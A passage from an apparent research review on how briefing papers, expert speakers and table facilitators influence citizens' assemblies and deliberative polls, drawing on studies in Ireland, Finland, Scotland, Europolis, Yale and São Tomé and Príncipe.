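The people who attended changed their minds on several questions where the readers did not. Among those who attended, opposition to a property tax fell from 58 to 40 per cent and support for water charges rose from 62 to 85 per cent. The readers' views did not change significantly on either. The largest difference was over selling state assets, where opposition rose from 49 to 91 per cent among those who attended but went from 53 to 49 per cent among the readers, who had the same papers by the same experts. The groups differed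 less on a broader question about cutting spending. Support rose by eight points among those who attended and by five in each of the other groups, so most of that change was probably not caused by the assembly.

These groups were not random. The readers were less interested in politics than the people who attended. They had agreed by telephone to read about the budget deficit, but nobody checked whether they had opened the papers, and some may well not have.

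The averages may also hide some of the papers' effect, because they would stay the same if half the readers moved one way and half moved equally far the other way. O'Malley and colleagues therefore compared how far individuals moved in either direction. By this measure, the people who attended moved significantly more than the readers on only two of eight questions, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees. Some of the readers' movement must be noise, because people rarely answer a telephone survey the same way twice. But it's possible that the papers moved people's opinions in different directions, and that the event moved them in the same direction.

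The two experts agreed on both of those questions. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing what one-sided information does to a panel, and a rise of 42 points is very large. The experts may have agreed because the case was strong, but members who heard no competent opponent were in a poor position to judge that. They could not have told from the papers or the number of experts in the room that they were hearing only one side.

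### When opinion moves before anyone sits down

Other studies found that most of the change happened earlier. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and questioned its 12 members between the evidence and the discussion. The jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which people weigh arguments in their own heads as they learn about a subject.

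Twelve jurors is a very small sample. The information phase also had an advantage because it came first, and discussion can't convince a juror whom the evidence has already convinced. Information phases normally include speakers as well, so the result applies to evidence in general and is of little use for judging the effect of a written briefing alone.

O'Malley and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a Danish Deliberative Poll on joining the euro. Opinions changed more between the recruitment interview and an interview three weeks later, after the briefing had arrived, than over the deliberative weekend. The researchers point out that the interviews used different methods and that the poll had no control group.

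Better figures come from Europolis, a Deliberative Poll on immigration and climate change that brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels before the European Parliament elections of 2009. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, reports participants' average answers at recruitment, on arrival and at the end, on scales from 0 to 10:

| Attitude | At recruitment | On arrival | At the end |
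|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance towards immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 |
| Seriousness of immigration as a problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 |
| Priority for climate over economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 |
| Seriousness of climate change as a problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 |

By the time participants arrived, nearly two-thirds of the change on the seriousness of immigration had happened, as had slightly more than half of the change on the other three measures. The briefing may have caused this early movement, but so may the election campaign then under way, or participants' knowledge that they would soon be discussing these subjects with strangers. The control group's answers can't show which of these was responsible, because interviewers questioned the group only in April and August. But the priority it gave to climate rose from 5.56 to 5.80 over those months, so some of the participants' early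 movement on climate probably reflected a wider change in public opinion.

Sanders also tried to find out what had changed people's minds. Participants rated how useful the briefing, the experts, the politicians and informal conversations had been in clarifying their thinking. Their ratings of the briefing did not predict change in any of the eight attitudes he examined, and hardly anything else did either. Of the 72 possible effects he tested, four were significant in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce.

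This doesn't rule out an influence from the briefing. Everyone at Europolis received the same documents, so comparing participants with one another could not have revealed a slant that moved them all by the same amount. A document's framing can also influence readers who don't find the document useful.

### Why the studies disagree

Familiarity with the issue explains part of the pattern. Immigration, climate change, the euro and the New Haven airport were all well-known issues, and on each of them much of the change in opinion came before the event. Few people had thought about revenue sharing, and opinion on it changed during the sessions. The Irish pilot is an exception, because taxes and spending cuts were among the most familiar issues in Ireland in 2011, yet the event changed opinion a lot and the briefing papers did not.

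One difference is that the Irish readers had no discussion to prepare for. People who expect to spend a weekend discussing an issue have a reason to read and talk about it beforehand. Farrar and colleagues suspect that much of the change at home came from conversations with friends, family and colleagues. This would explain why New Haven participants moved early on the airport, which people around them had opinions about, but not on revenue sharing. It would also mean that some of the apparent effect of a briefing comes from expecting to discuss the issue.

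An American experiment supports the idea that it matters how people engage with a document. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, who note that the Australian jury study had no control group, recruited constituents of two US senators in 2017 to consider immigration reform. They analysed 402 people in three groups:

- 198 people watched videos on the policy options and their drawbacks, and discussed them in small online groups by text.
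- 102 people worked through the same videos and questions alone, in a survey that made it hard to rush.
- 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

Across 41 questions about satisfaction, knowledge, emotions, trust and similar outcomes, working alone through the material raised scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points compared with merely having access to it, and discussion raised them by 5.8 points. On the questions about whether participants felt they had learned something or changed their minds, the gains were 5 points for working alone and 9 for discussion. People who worked alone did slightly better on the factual quiz, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Working alone through the material therefore produced more than half of the average benefit of discussion.

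The experiment doesn't show whether either method would move a panel's verdict, because Minozzi and colleagues asked people whether they had changed their minds, and two people who moved in opposite directions would both count as a gain. The Irish and New Haven studies measured where average opinion ended up, which is what a commissioner with a preferred answer would care about.

The evidence suggests that sending people a document does little to change their opinions. A briefing matters more when people expect to use it, and probably most when a facilitator takes a table of members through its arguments. Someone who wants to steer a panel has a better opportunity when the subject is obscure, because members arrive without much of an opinion, their friends can't tell them what the briefing left out, and most of what they say to each other on the first morning will come from it.

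### Can discussion cancel a slanted briefing?

The political scientist James Druckman tested a version of this question in experiments on framing effects, published in 2004. Framing effects occur when people choose differently depending on how the options are worded. Druckman used logically equivalent descriptions, such as saying that a programme will leave 95 per cent of people in work or that it will leave 5 per cent unemployed. The wording affected people's choices when they saw only one version. The effect largely disappeared when they also saw the opposite wording, or discussed the problem with people who had seen it. Discussion among people who had all seen the same wording reduced the effect less reliably.

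This is not very encouraging for panels, because organisers mix ages, districts and opinions by assigning members to tables at random, but everyone has read the same briefing. On a familiar issue, members' existing opinions may counter the briefing's wording, much as the opposite wording would. Someone who has complained about aircraft noise for ten years already knows that airport expansion has drawbacks. On an unfamiliar issue, there may be nobody at the table who had formed an opinion before reading the briefing.

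Slanted wording is also the easiest kind of slant to undo, since anyone given a figure of 95% can work out the other 5%. An omission is corrected only if somebody knows the missing fact and mentions it. O'Malley and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus in which group members did not share information in the way advocates of deliberation would expect. Even if one member in eight knows about the roads and policing, the other seven may never hear about them.

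The usual remedy is to include both sides in the briefing. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing frames through experiments with adults and students on urban growth and on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They found that framing effects depend heavily on the quality of the frames. So a briefing that gives each side a page can still be biased if it presents one side's best argument and a weak argument for the other. A good advisory board can catch this, but only if each side sends someone who knows its best argument.

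### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have given comparable panels, or two halves of the same panel, accurate briefings with opposite slants and then compared their conclusions. The framing experiments varied how an issue was described to people, but not in a panel's briefing. The studies of briefings examined whether people had received information, when they discussed it or how carefully they had to read it, but none varied its slant.

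The existing results are a poor measure of how much a briefing's writer can influence a panel. A briefing may change many minds because it contains facts that any honest writer would have included, which wouldn't be evidence of the writer's influence. A balanced briefing might leave average opinion unchanged because its arguments pull in opposite directions, even though a slanted briefing on the same subject could move it.

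One reason for the gap is that a panel has a public job to do. Farrar and colleagues observe that if researchers give participants substantively different experiences, only some get the best one, which leaves fewer people from whom to estimate considered public opinion. Few organisers would want to tell a minister that half the panel had read a deliberately slanted briefing. The New Haven experiment avoided this problem by varying only the order in which participants discussed two issues, so everyone eventually discussed both.

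The same design could test the effect of slant. Advocates on each side would write an accurate briefing, and half the participants would read and discuss one while the other half read and discussed the other. Participants would answer the questions, swap briefings, continue the discussion and answer again. The difference between the two groups' first answers would measure the effect of slant, and any difference between their second answers would show how much of that effect remained after they had considered the other side's case.

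Such an experiment would need many participants. Based on the standard errors for revenue sharing, an event the size of New Haven's could reliably detect a gap as small as about 0.22, or two-thirds of the morning session's effect. Detecting a gap half that size would take more than 500 participants, and still more if people at the same table influence one another. A slant too small for either event to detect could still matter on a panel like the Irish drugs assembly, where a single vote decided the recommendation on cannabis.

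## Does the choice of speakers shape what a panel discusses and recommends?

Speakers, unlike briefings, can answer members' questions. In the 2016–18 Irish assembly, a session usually opened with three to five talks. Members then discussed them privately at their tables and agreed on questions, which the speakers answered in public. This lets members test what they hear, but they can question only the experts who were invited, so whoever chooses the speakers has a good deal of influence.

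Researchers have measured speakers' influence in the Irish assembly and in a Finnish experiment. Speakers clearly affect what members ask about and probably affect which specific proposals reach the ballot. There is much less evidence that they change members' general opinions, but the one experiment on this was too small to be conclusive.

### How organisers find speakers

The Irish assembly heard 21 speakers on climate change. The steering group, made up of the chair and some elected members, shaped the choice of speakers and consulted the expert advisers, according to *Climate Change Communication and Public Engagement in Interpersonal Deliberative Settings* (Muradova, Walker and Colli, 2020). One adviser told the researchers that the main criteria were a wide range of balanced perspectives and the ability to communicate. This is compatible with Courant's account that the advisers proposed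 the speakers, because members who are new to climate policy can turn down a name but are unlikely to know many names to suggest.

Fifteen of the 21 speakers were experts, who mostly presented scientific information. The other six had personal experience, including a man who had persuaded his colleagues to recycle and save energy at work. Six of the 21 were women.

Balance among speakers is hard to define. On abortion, equal numbers of speakers for and against would have suited the first ballot, which asked whether to keep Article 40.3.3. That split would have been less useful for the last ballot, where members chose between 12 weeks, 22 weeks and no limit for each of a long list of grounds. A campaigner who opposes all abortion can do little to help a member choose between 12 weeks and 22. That member needs doctors and lawyers, whose professions may lean one way. Organisers could try to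 reflect public opinion, reflect specialist opinion, or give every option on the ballot an equal hearing. These approaches are all defensible, but they would produce different lists of speakers.

The choice of speakers also depends on who is free on a Saturday. In 2013–14, three citizens' juries with 47 members in total discussed wind farms in Scotland. The organisers wanted the same five witnesses at each jury: a neutral one to introduce the subject, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Few candidates could attend all three, so the organisers approached 25 people and ended up with seven. One of the seven sat on the board that had drawn up the list of candidates, and spoke only because the organisers could find nobody else. They had invited several women, but none could come.

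The Scottish witnesses received expenses but no fee. All three who spoke in favour of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body, so a day in front of a jury was presumably close to their ordinary work, whereas an academic or a local resident would have had to give up a weekend. The choice of speakers can therefore favour organised interests without anyone intending it.

### What members ask about

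Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023), in *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, tested whether members of the 2016–18 assembly went on to discuss what the speakers had talked about. They downloaded the automatic captions of the assembly's videos, more than 380,000 words covering 64 talks, 24 question sessions and 19 other items, such as opening addresses and votes.

Müller and colleagues then ran a separate topic model for each subject. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. In the sessions on ageing, for example, "pension" and "retirement" might belong to one group and "housing" and "rent" to another. The model estimates how much of each text belongs to each group, but it has no information about what the words mean, so the researchers read typical texts and then name the topics. They settled on 10 topics for abortion,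 nine for climate change, eight for ageing and seven for referendums.

For each talk, the researchers compared each topic's share of the words with its largest share in any question session among the next five agenda items. Suppose a speaker spends 80 per cent of her talk on pensions, and pensions then take up 20 per cent of one of these sessions and 45 per cent of another. The analysis pairs the 80 with the 45. The researchers then ran a regression on all these pairs to estimate the typical relationship between the two shares, allowing for the length of the sessions and how common each topic was overall.

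When a speaker spoke almost entirely about one topic, the model predicted that the topic would fill about half of a later question session (95 per cent confidence interval: 40 to 70 per cent). The content of opening addresses and other routine items did not predict the questions in this way. Using a topic's average share instead of its largest share, or leaving out any one of the four subjects, barely changed the results. Müller and colleagues conclude that experts structure the discussion but do not dominate it.

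The figure may overstate how far members followed the speakers. Members had to put their questions to the people who had just spoken, so they had little reason to ask, for example, a pensions economist about nursing homes. The organisers had also planned the sessions around themes, so the questions might have matched the talks even with different speakers. Opening addresses are a poor check on this because they are largely about procedure.

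The transcripts of the question sessions also include the speakers' answers, which probably account for most of the words. Müller and colleagues checked four sessions by hand and judged that 63 of 69 answers addressed the question directly. But a speaker can answer a question directly and still spend most of the answer on a favourite subject.

Recordings of the table discussions would be better evidence, but nobody made any. Müller and colleagues treat the questions as a summary of what the tables had discussed. They cite surveys in which almost all members said that they had enough chance to speak and that nobody dominated their table. But each table had to agree on its questions, so a worry that one member raised and the others dropped would not appear among them. A table could also have spent most of its time on a topic the speakers had not mentioned, then asked a question the speakers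 could answer.

Members seem to have taken up the topics of female speakers less than those of male speakers. Müller and colleagues took each speaker's main topic and subtracted its share of the talk from its share of the later questions. A score of zero means that the topic had the same share of both, while a score near −1 means that it filled nearly all of the talk but almost none of the questions. Women scored 0.22 lower than men, and academics scored 0.24 lower than other speakers. In the pensions example, a drop of 0.22 would reduce the topic's share of the questions from 45 to 23 per cent.

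This measure disadvantages speakers who stick to one topic, because the share of a talk that is 95 per cent about pensions can drop by more than the share of one that is 40 per cent. The earlier regression largely avoids this problem. When Müller and colleagues repeated it using only the talks, the gap between men and women remained, but the gap between academics and other speakers was small and not statistically significant. Their evidence about academics therefore does not fully support their advice to invite more practitioners. The finding about women is firmer, although it comes from only 23 talks and they could not establish the reason for it.

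Muradova and colleagues cite similar evidence from an experiment by Edana Beauvais, in which both men and women were more open to revising their opinions after a counterargument from a man than after an identical one from a woman. If this happens on panels too, members might take up fewer points from a side represented by three women than from one represented by three men, even though the programme would look balanced. The choice of speakers may also affect who takes part. The Loop's *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion* argues that more diverse witnesses are likely to increase engagement among members of marginalised groups.

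### From the talk to the ballot

People can ask about a subject without recommending anything, so Muradova and colleagues checked which of the 21 climate speakers' proposals reached the ballot. They listed every new policy that a speaker suggested in a talk or question session. A proposal scored 3 if it appeared on the ballot almost exactly as proposed, 2 if its main idea appeared in another form, 1 if the ballot only covered a related topic, and 0 if it was absent. They then averaged each speaker's scores.

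They also graded how well the speakers communicated, using a handbook written for scientists on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Its six principles are to be confident, talk about the real world, connect with what matters to the audience, tell a human story, lead with what you know and use effective visuals. Coders watched every talk twice. A second coder graded a fifth of the talks, and at first the two disagreed too often on three of the principles. After the researchers merged the top two grades, the coders agreed 82 per cent of the time on average, but only half the time on one principle.

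Twenty-one speakers are too few for a regression with several explanatory variables. Muradova and colleagues instead used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of characteristics that reliably go with success. The method treats each characteristic as a set and scores how far each speaker belongs to it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The sets included effective communicators, speakers who made many proposals, speakers whose proposals others repeated, and speakers who got a high proportion of their proposals onto the ballot. Different combinations can lead to the same result, and a characteristic that helps in one combination may make no difference in another.

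Proposals tended to succeed when other speakers repeated them. One speaker made nine proposals, and five reached the ballot. Other speakers had repeated four of those five, up to seven times.

Speakers could also succeed by standing out. Experts did this by communicating well and making many proposals. One who described a local council's best practices got five of seven proposals onto the ballot. Speakers with personal experience did better when they made only a few. The founder of a non-profit that gives surplus food to people in need made four, all about food waste, and two reached the ballot, although no other speaker had mentioned the subject.

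The food-waste speaker is the clearest sign in these studies that the choice of speakers can change what a panel recommends. If the organisers had invited someone else, food waste might well have been missing from the ballot. Some of the public submissions may have raised it too, but far more members will have heard the speaker than read the submissions.

Organisers also have some control over how often members hear a proposal. Seven speakers may recommend electric cars because the evidence favours them, because they are already widely discussed in Irish climate policy, or because the organisers happened to invite speakers who like them. Members can't easily tell which. Muradova and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a proposal more credible or easier to remember, but they accept that a proposal's prominence in public debate could explain both its repetition and its success. The most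 repeated proposals were broad ones, such as wind energy and electric vehicles, which fits that explanation.

These patterns rest on very few people. Four characteristics, each present or absent, make 16 possible combinations, with about 1.3 speakers per combination on average. Only six speakers had been invited for their personal experience, so the finding that such speakers should make few proposals may depend on two or three of them. Muradova and colleagues also describe effective communication as necessary for success, but this seems to conflict with one of their own models, in which men whose proposals others repeated did well whether or not they communicated effectively.

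Where good communicators succeeded, their arguments may have been the reason. The coders gave credit for concrete examples and for connecting with the audience's concerns, and someone with a strong case for insulating public buildings would probably offer both. Muradova and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective way to grade the arguments, which makes it hard to judge whether speakers informed the panel or steered it. If members would have rejected the same reasons from a duller speaker, the speaker's manner helped persuade them, and organisers who choose speakers partly for their manner are choosing whose proposals get that advantage.

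The ballot is also an imperfect measure of what members wanted. Muradova and colleagues treat a proposal's appearance on the ballot as a sign that members had taken it up, and write that the draft's wording was reached by consensus. But if Courant is right that the chair and advisers firmly controlled this ballot, some proposals may have reached it because the advisers liked them. The advisers also helped choose the speakers, and may have preferred people whose ideas they already shared. The ballot would then match the talks even if the talks had persuaded nobody.

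The study is less helpful on the recommendations that surprised people most. An adviser said three proposals were especially sensitive because of their cost to citizens: a carbon tax, a tax on agriculture and an end to subsidies for peat extraction. Muradova and colleagues added cost to their analysis but got no meaningful result, perhaps because most speakers mixed costly proposals with cheap ones. It remains unclear whether the speakers persuaded members to accept these costs or whether members were already more willing to pay than politicians had assumed.

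### Changing the order of the experts

Leino, Kulha and colleagues (2022) measured opinions directly in *Expert hearings in mini-publics*. They held an online panel in Finland on 13 and 14 March 2021 about the government's measures against COVID-19. Seventy people took part throughout, in two groups of 35 that had no contact with each other. On Saturday, one group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other questioned the doctor in charge of a city's pandemic response and an epidemiologist. On Sunday, each group questioned the other pair of experts.

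Members watched short videos about the experts' credentials, then split into small groups to write questions. The experts answered these questions instead of giving lectures, and each had about two minutes per question. The small groups discussed the answers after lunch. Members completed a survey when they were recruited in February and again at the end of each day.

Leino and colleagues expected the health experts to increase support for tight restrictions and the legal and social experts to reduce it. They also expected whoever spoke first to have the more lasting influence. They added up how acceptable members found five restrictions, such as closing schools and limiting public events, to get a score from 0 to 50. They also asked members, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the government should rely on clear restrictions and orders instead of recommendations.

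| Measure | Experts heard on Saturday | At recruitment | Change by Saturday evening | Change on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for restrictions (0–50) | Legal and social | 37.45 | +2.40 | +0.34 |
| Support for restrictions (0–50) | Health | 35.03 | +1.74 | +0.66 |
| Orders over recommendations (1–5) | Legal and social | 3.91 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Orders over recommendations (1–5) | Health | 3.43 | +0.46 | −0.63 |

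Support for restrictions rose in both groups. By Saturday evening it had risen slightly more among those who had heard the legal and social experts, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The epidemic probably explains most of the rise. In a separate survey of 131 people at about the time of the event, average support was 38.91, compared with 36.14 among people who had answered the recruitment survey but did not take part.

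Leino and colleagues conclude that neither the experts' field nor the order of the hearings had a systematic effect. Members' views changed clearly only on orders and recommendations. Those who heard the health experts first became more favourable to orders on Saturday, then less favourable on Sunday after hearing the legal and social experts. Each pair of experts may have persuaded them, with the second cancelling the effect of the first. But an unusually high reading on Saturday evening would also produce a rise followed by a fall, and the other group's views hardly changed after it heard the health experts on Sunday.

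With 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an important effect. The published standard errors imply that it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 5.5 points in how much the two groups' support for restrictions changed on Saturday. That is more than twice the average change of 2.57 points over the whole weekend. The true threshold is probably higher, because this calculation treats people as independent, but those in the same small group influence one another.

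### Why the results differ

By Sunday evening, both Finnish groups had heard the same four people, so their final answers can only show the effect of the order. An organiser who wants a particular result can do more by leaving someone out than by changing the order. Saturday's comparison comes closer to testing the effect of leaving someone out, because the groups had heard different experts by then.

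But the two pairs of experts had a lot in common. The law professor was one of the key experts consulted on Finland's pandemic legislation, and the doctor had helped to put it into practice. Members were told in every hearing that Finland had done relatively well compared with other countries. If that view influenced them, it influenced both groups, so comparing the groups could not reveal the effect. An economist who thought the restrictions were a serious mistake might have changed the discussion far more than swapping Saturday's experts with Sunday's.

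The Finnish experts mostly answered questions that members had written, whereas an Irish speaker could choose what to cover in a prepared talk before members asked anything. This may partly explain why the Finnish experts had no measurable effect, and it would be risky to assume the same result for an assembly that starts with lectures.

Even so, the experts' fields affected what the Finnish members asked. Members asked the legal and social experts about emergency powers, and also asked them most of their questions about the harmful side effects of restrictions. They asked the health experts about vaccination coverage and new variants. This agrees with what Müller and colleagues found in Ireland. Speakers can decide the topic of a conversation without changing members' opinions, especially if members have lived with the policy for a year.

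Speakers' influence also depends on whether members already have a view on the question. Finns in March 2021 already had views on closing restaurants, whereas few Irish members can have arrived with a view on the details of food-waste policy, so one good talk could give them both the idea and the main reason for it. The New Haven results followed the same pattern. Someone trying to steer a climate panel through its speakers would therefore probably have more success adding or removing specific measures than changing how much members care about the climate.

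Most of the eleven Irish members whom Muradova and colleagues interviewed credited both the talks and the discussion for their decisions. In discussion, panel members can reject a speaker's proposal or find a problem the speaker missed, but they are much less likely to come up with a detailed proposal that no speaker, briefing or submission has mentioned.

### Do members defer to experts?

Deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without weighing the reasons. A member who can't check an epidemiologist's estimate of how many infections a curfew would prevent may do well to accept it. But the epidemiologist has no special authority on whether preventing those infections justifies keeping people at home. Members may still extend their trust in the estimate to the policy, particularly if the expert presents the two together.

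About six months after the Scottish juries' hearings, researchers interviewed the seven witnesses. At least three saw their role as educating the jurors, and four doubted how much the jurors could learn in the time available. The witnesses were also suspicious of one another. Müller and colleagues recall that private-sector witnesses faced accusations of being an "industry mouthpiece", while non-academic witnesses saw the academics as "loose cannons" whom nobody could hold to account.

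The jurors were more critical than some of the witnesses assumed. They found the neutral witness's introduction helpful but questioned whether he was neutral. They had good reason to, because the two sides could correct each other's claims about noise or subsidies, but nobody had the job of correcting his account of the background. The neutral speaker's place on the programme is probably the most useful one for anyone who wants to steer a panel.

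Irish members could be sceptical too. After the climate sessions, one wrote that the organisers should "lock the scientists away" and bring practitioners to the front. In Finland, members rated how convincing the experts' answers were, giving an average of 3.52 out of 5 on Saturday and 3.94 on Sunday. Both groups gave higher ratings on Sunday, whichever pair of experts they heard that day. The ratings suggest that members were not in awe of the experts, but they don't rule out deference, since someone can find an answer only fairly convincing and still vote as the expert recommends.

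Newig's broader review of 92 empirical studies, *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, supports the view that deference depends on the circumstances. He finds substantial evidence that experts influence both discussions and recommendations, through mechanisms that include deference to authority, framing, agenda-setting and experts' greater knowledge of the subject. These mechanisms were more pronounced when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or the choice of experts was opaque or narrow. With more time, competing experts and neutral facilitation, members reinterpreted what they heard and reached their own judgments.

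Newig's conclusion fits the individual studies well, but his conference abstract does not include effect sizes or the number of the 92 studies that measured opinions before and after a hearing. The abstract is more useful for identifying risky conditions than for estimating how many votes a speaker can change. In *Scientific Expertise in Citizen Assemblies*, Newig also notes a need for studies that compare political and cultural settings.

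Removing the speakers would not remove the experts' influence. In a Dutch consultation on climate policy, more than 10,000 people compared policy options online. There were no speakers, so organisers did not have to choose between rival ones, and no speaker's charisma could sway participants. But experts had helped to design the exercise, and their estimates of what each option would achieve appeared on the screen as if they were plain facts. Participants who doubted a figure could not ask a speaker where it came from, as Irish members could.

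## Can a facilitator change what a panel decides?

Organisers give the facilitator at each table authority over the discussion because otherwise the most confident people tend to do most of the talking. But a facilitator could also use that authority to help one side. Field experiments at an American university and in an African island state suggest that facilitators who hold or express opinions can strongly influence their groups. Trained facilitators who keep their opinions to themselves probably have a smaller effect, but most of the research on them was designed to study other questions.

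### What a facilitator controls

The facilitator decides who speaks and for how long. Suppose seven members have 40 minutes to discuss closing a town centre to cars. If the facilitator lets a shopkeeper talk about lost trade for 16 minutes, the other six have four minutes each.

The facilitator also decides which remarks the group discusses. Asking "what do the rest of you think?" after one comment can start a ten-minute discussion, while "thank you, who's next?" usually moves the group on. The facilitator can also close the discussion straight after a good argument, which leaves no time for anyone to answer it.

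Facilitators have the most freedom when they summarise. If three members support the closure, three oppose it and one is undecided, a facilitator could truthfully tell the full panel either that most of the table was not in favour or that most of the table was not against. Irish recommendations start from such summaries, so the facilitator's choice could affect what reaches the ballot.

Members can correct a facilitator's summary if they hear it. They are less likely to notice that nobody followed up a remark, and members at other tables can't check a facilitator's report of a discussion they didn't attend.

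Some facilitators are much less subtle. The political scientist Paolo Spada spent three months in 2009 attending meetings of the council that oversees participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help to decide how the city spends its money. *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, his 2013 paper with James Vreeland, reports that moderators there shouted, interrupted, manipulated the agenda and warned that people who criticised the city government would get no city funding for their projects. The case shows what can happen when the person running a discussion has a stake in the result, although the council isn't a randomly selected panel.

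### The Yale experiment

Spada and Vreeland tested a much milder kind of influence at Yale University in 2007. The 107 students in an introductory politics course were to decide their own writing and exam requirements by a majority vote that would bind the whole class. The students knew they would vote, but not that they were in an experiment.

In the fifth week of the course, the researchers randomly divided the students in each weekly class into small groups, 24 in all, with four to six students in each. Twelve graduate students acted as facilitators. The session had five steps:

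1. Students privately recorded which options they preferred, or that they were indifferent.
2. They discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes. They could have three short papers, or one short paper and one long one.
3. They voted on it by secret ballot.
4. They discussed the exam for 15 minutes. They could have a single final exam covering the whole course, or a midterm and a final that each covered part of it.
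5. They voted again by secret ballot.

The researchers randomly assigned each group's facilitator, separately for each discussion, to stay neutral or to back one of the options, so the same facilitator could be neutral about the papers and partisan about the exam. Partisan facilitators read out a short argument at the beginning, another halfway through and a third just before the vote. They could also nod or shake their heads to show whether they agreed with a student, but could do nothing else to persuade the group.

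The scripts gave sensible reasons for each option. Facilitators who backed the long paper said that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of writing, and that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one. Those who backed three short papers said these would prepare students for more of the exam. According to Spada and Vreeland, the scripts contained only information the professor had already given the whole class.

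The table shows how many students in each set of groups supported the more popular option before and after the discussion.

| Decision and facilitator | Students | Supported the popular option before | Voted for it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers** (popular option: three short papers) | | | |
| Neutral | 41 | 31 (76%) | 34 (83%) |
| Backed three short papers | 34 | 30 (88%) | 33 (97%) |
| Backed the long paper | 32 | 25 (78%) | 20 (62.5%) |
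| **Exam** (popular option: midterm and final) | | | |
| Neutral | 49 | 38 (78%) | 46 (94%) |
| Backed midterm and final | 31 | 23 (74%) | 30 (97%) |
| Backed a single final | 27 | 24 (89%) | 20 (74%) |

Spada and Vreeland measure the effect by comparing the final votes in the partisan groups with those in the neutral groups. On the papers, facilitators who backed three short papers raised the vote for that option by 14 percentage points, and those who backed the long paper raised its vote by 20.5 points. On the exam, facilitators who backed the single final cut the vote for the popular option by almost 20 points. Those who backed the popular option raised its vote by only three points, which could easily be chance.

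### Why the estimates are rough

Both votes were lopsided, which limits what the experiment can show. With a neutral facilitator, 94 per cent of students voted for the midterm and final, so a facilitator who backed that option could have added at most six points. The effect of backing the popular option may have been small because there was hardly anyone left to persuade. The results for facilitators who backed the unpopular option are more informative, because they had many more students to win over.

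The 14-point effect falls to about seven points, and is no longer statistically significant, when Spada and Vreeland take students' initial preferences into account. In the groups whose facilitators backed three short papers, 88 per cent of students already preferred that option, against 76 per cent in the neutral groups. The same adjustment slightly increases the effect of backing the long paper, to 23 points.

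Even that effect is uncertain. The original estimate was 20.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to 41. The interval should probably be wider because, as in the Finnish experiment, the calculation treats people in the same group as independent. If the correlation between the votes of two students in the same group were 0.1, the interval would run from about −3 to 44 points. The interval for the single final exam, originally 4 to 36 points, would still just exclude zero.

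In *Participatory Decision Making*, an earlier version of the study, Spada and Vreeland (2010) counted how many students changed their position in the two discussions combined. When a facilitator argued for an option a student didn't already prefer, 25 of 66 changed. With a neutral facilitator, 15 of 90 did. When the facilitator backed the option a student already preferred, none of 58 changed.

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Students who began indifferent appear in the first two categories but can't appear in the third, because they had no preference for the facilitator to support. Eight of the 15 changes under neutral facilitators came from indifferent students who picked a side. Among students who began with a preference, at least 28 per cent changed position when the facilitator argued against it, 9 per cent when the facilitator was neutral and none when the facilitator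 agreed. These differences are still large for three short scripted speeches.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speaker's status. An ordinary group member reading the same script might have persuaded just as many people. Spada and Vreeland describe a later laboratory experiment by J. Y. Park in which moderators whom participants saw as more expert had more influence, which suggests that status matters at least somewhat.

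### Leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

A national consultation in the island state of São Tomé and Príncipe provides evidence from outside the classroom. The United Nations Development Programme organised meetings nationwide where citizens discussed the country's economic priorities. The organisers randomly selected discussion leaders from a pool of civil society leaders and public officials, and some of those selected ran more than one group.

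Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used this random assignment to measure the leaders' influence. They found that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers. If leaders made no difference, two groups with the same leader would be no more alike, on average, than two groups with different leaders.

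That figure is an R-squared, the share of the differences between groups that a statistical model can account for. It doesn't mean that leaders changed the minds of a third of the participants or decided a third of the questions. How much influence it implies depends on how much the groups differed. Suppose support for spending on roads typically varies by 12 percentage points from group to group. If leaders account for a third of that variation, the typical leader moves a group by about seven points, because R-squared is based on squared differences and 12 times the square root of one third is 6.9. If groups typically differ by only three points, the same R-squared implies a shift of less than two points.

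Chance also raises an R-squared. Suppose 40 leaders run five groups each and have no influence. Some leaders will still happen to get groups that agree with one another, and on average the model will attribute about 20 per cent of the variation to leaders. With fewer groups per leader, the share would be higher. The right comparison for an estimate of a third is therefore the share that chance alone would produce, not zero. Humphreys's web page for the study includes a separate note on interpreting the figure, along with confidence intervals.

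Humphreys and his colleagues also found that opinions moved towards the leaders' own preferences. This finding is weaker because they recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, by which time the groups might have influenced the leaders. The researchers considered this unlikely, since the leaders would have to be very influential and very easy to influence. But people who have talked for hours could plausibly influence each other. The Yale experiment avoids this problem because its researchers chose the facilitators' "preferences" at random.

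The São Tomé study has an advantage over the Yale study because its leaders worked without a script. But they were people of some standing, unlike most professional facilitators, so participants may have given their opinions extra weight.

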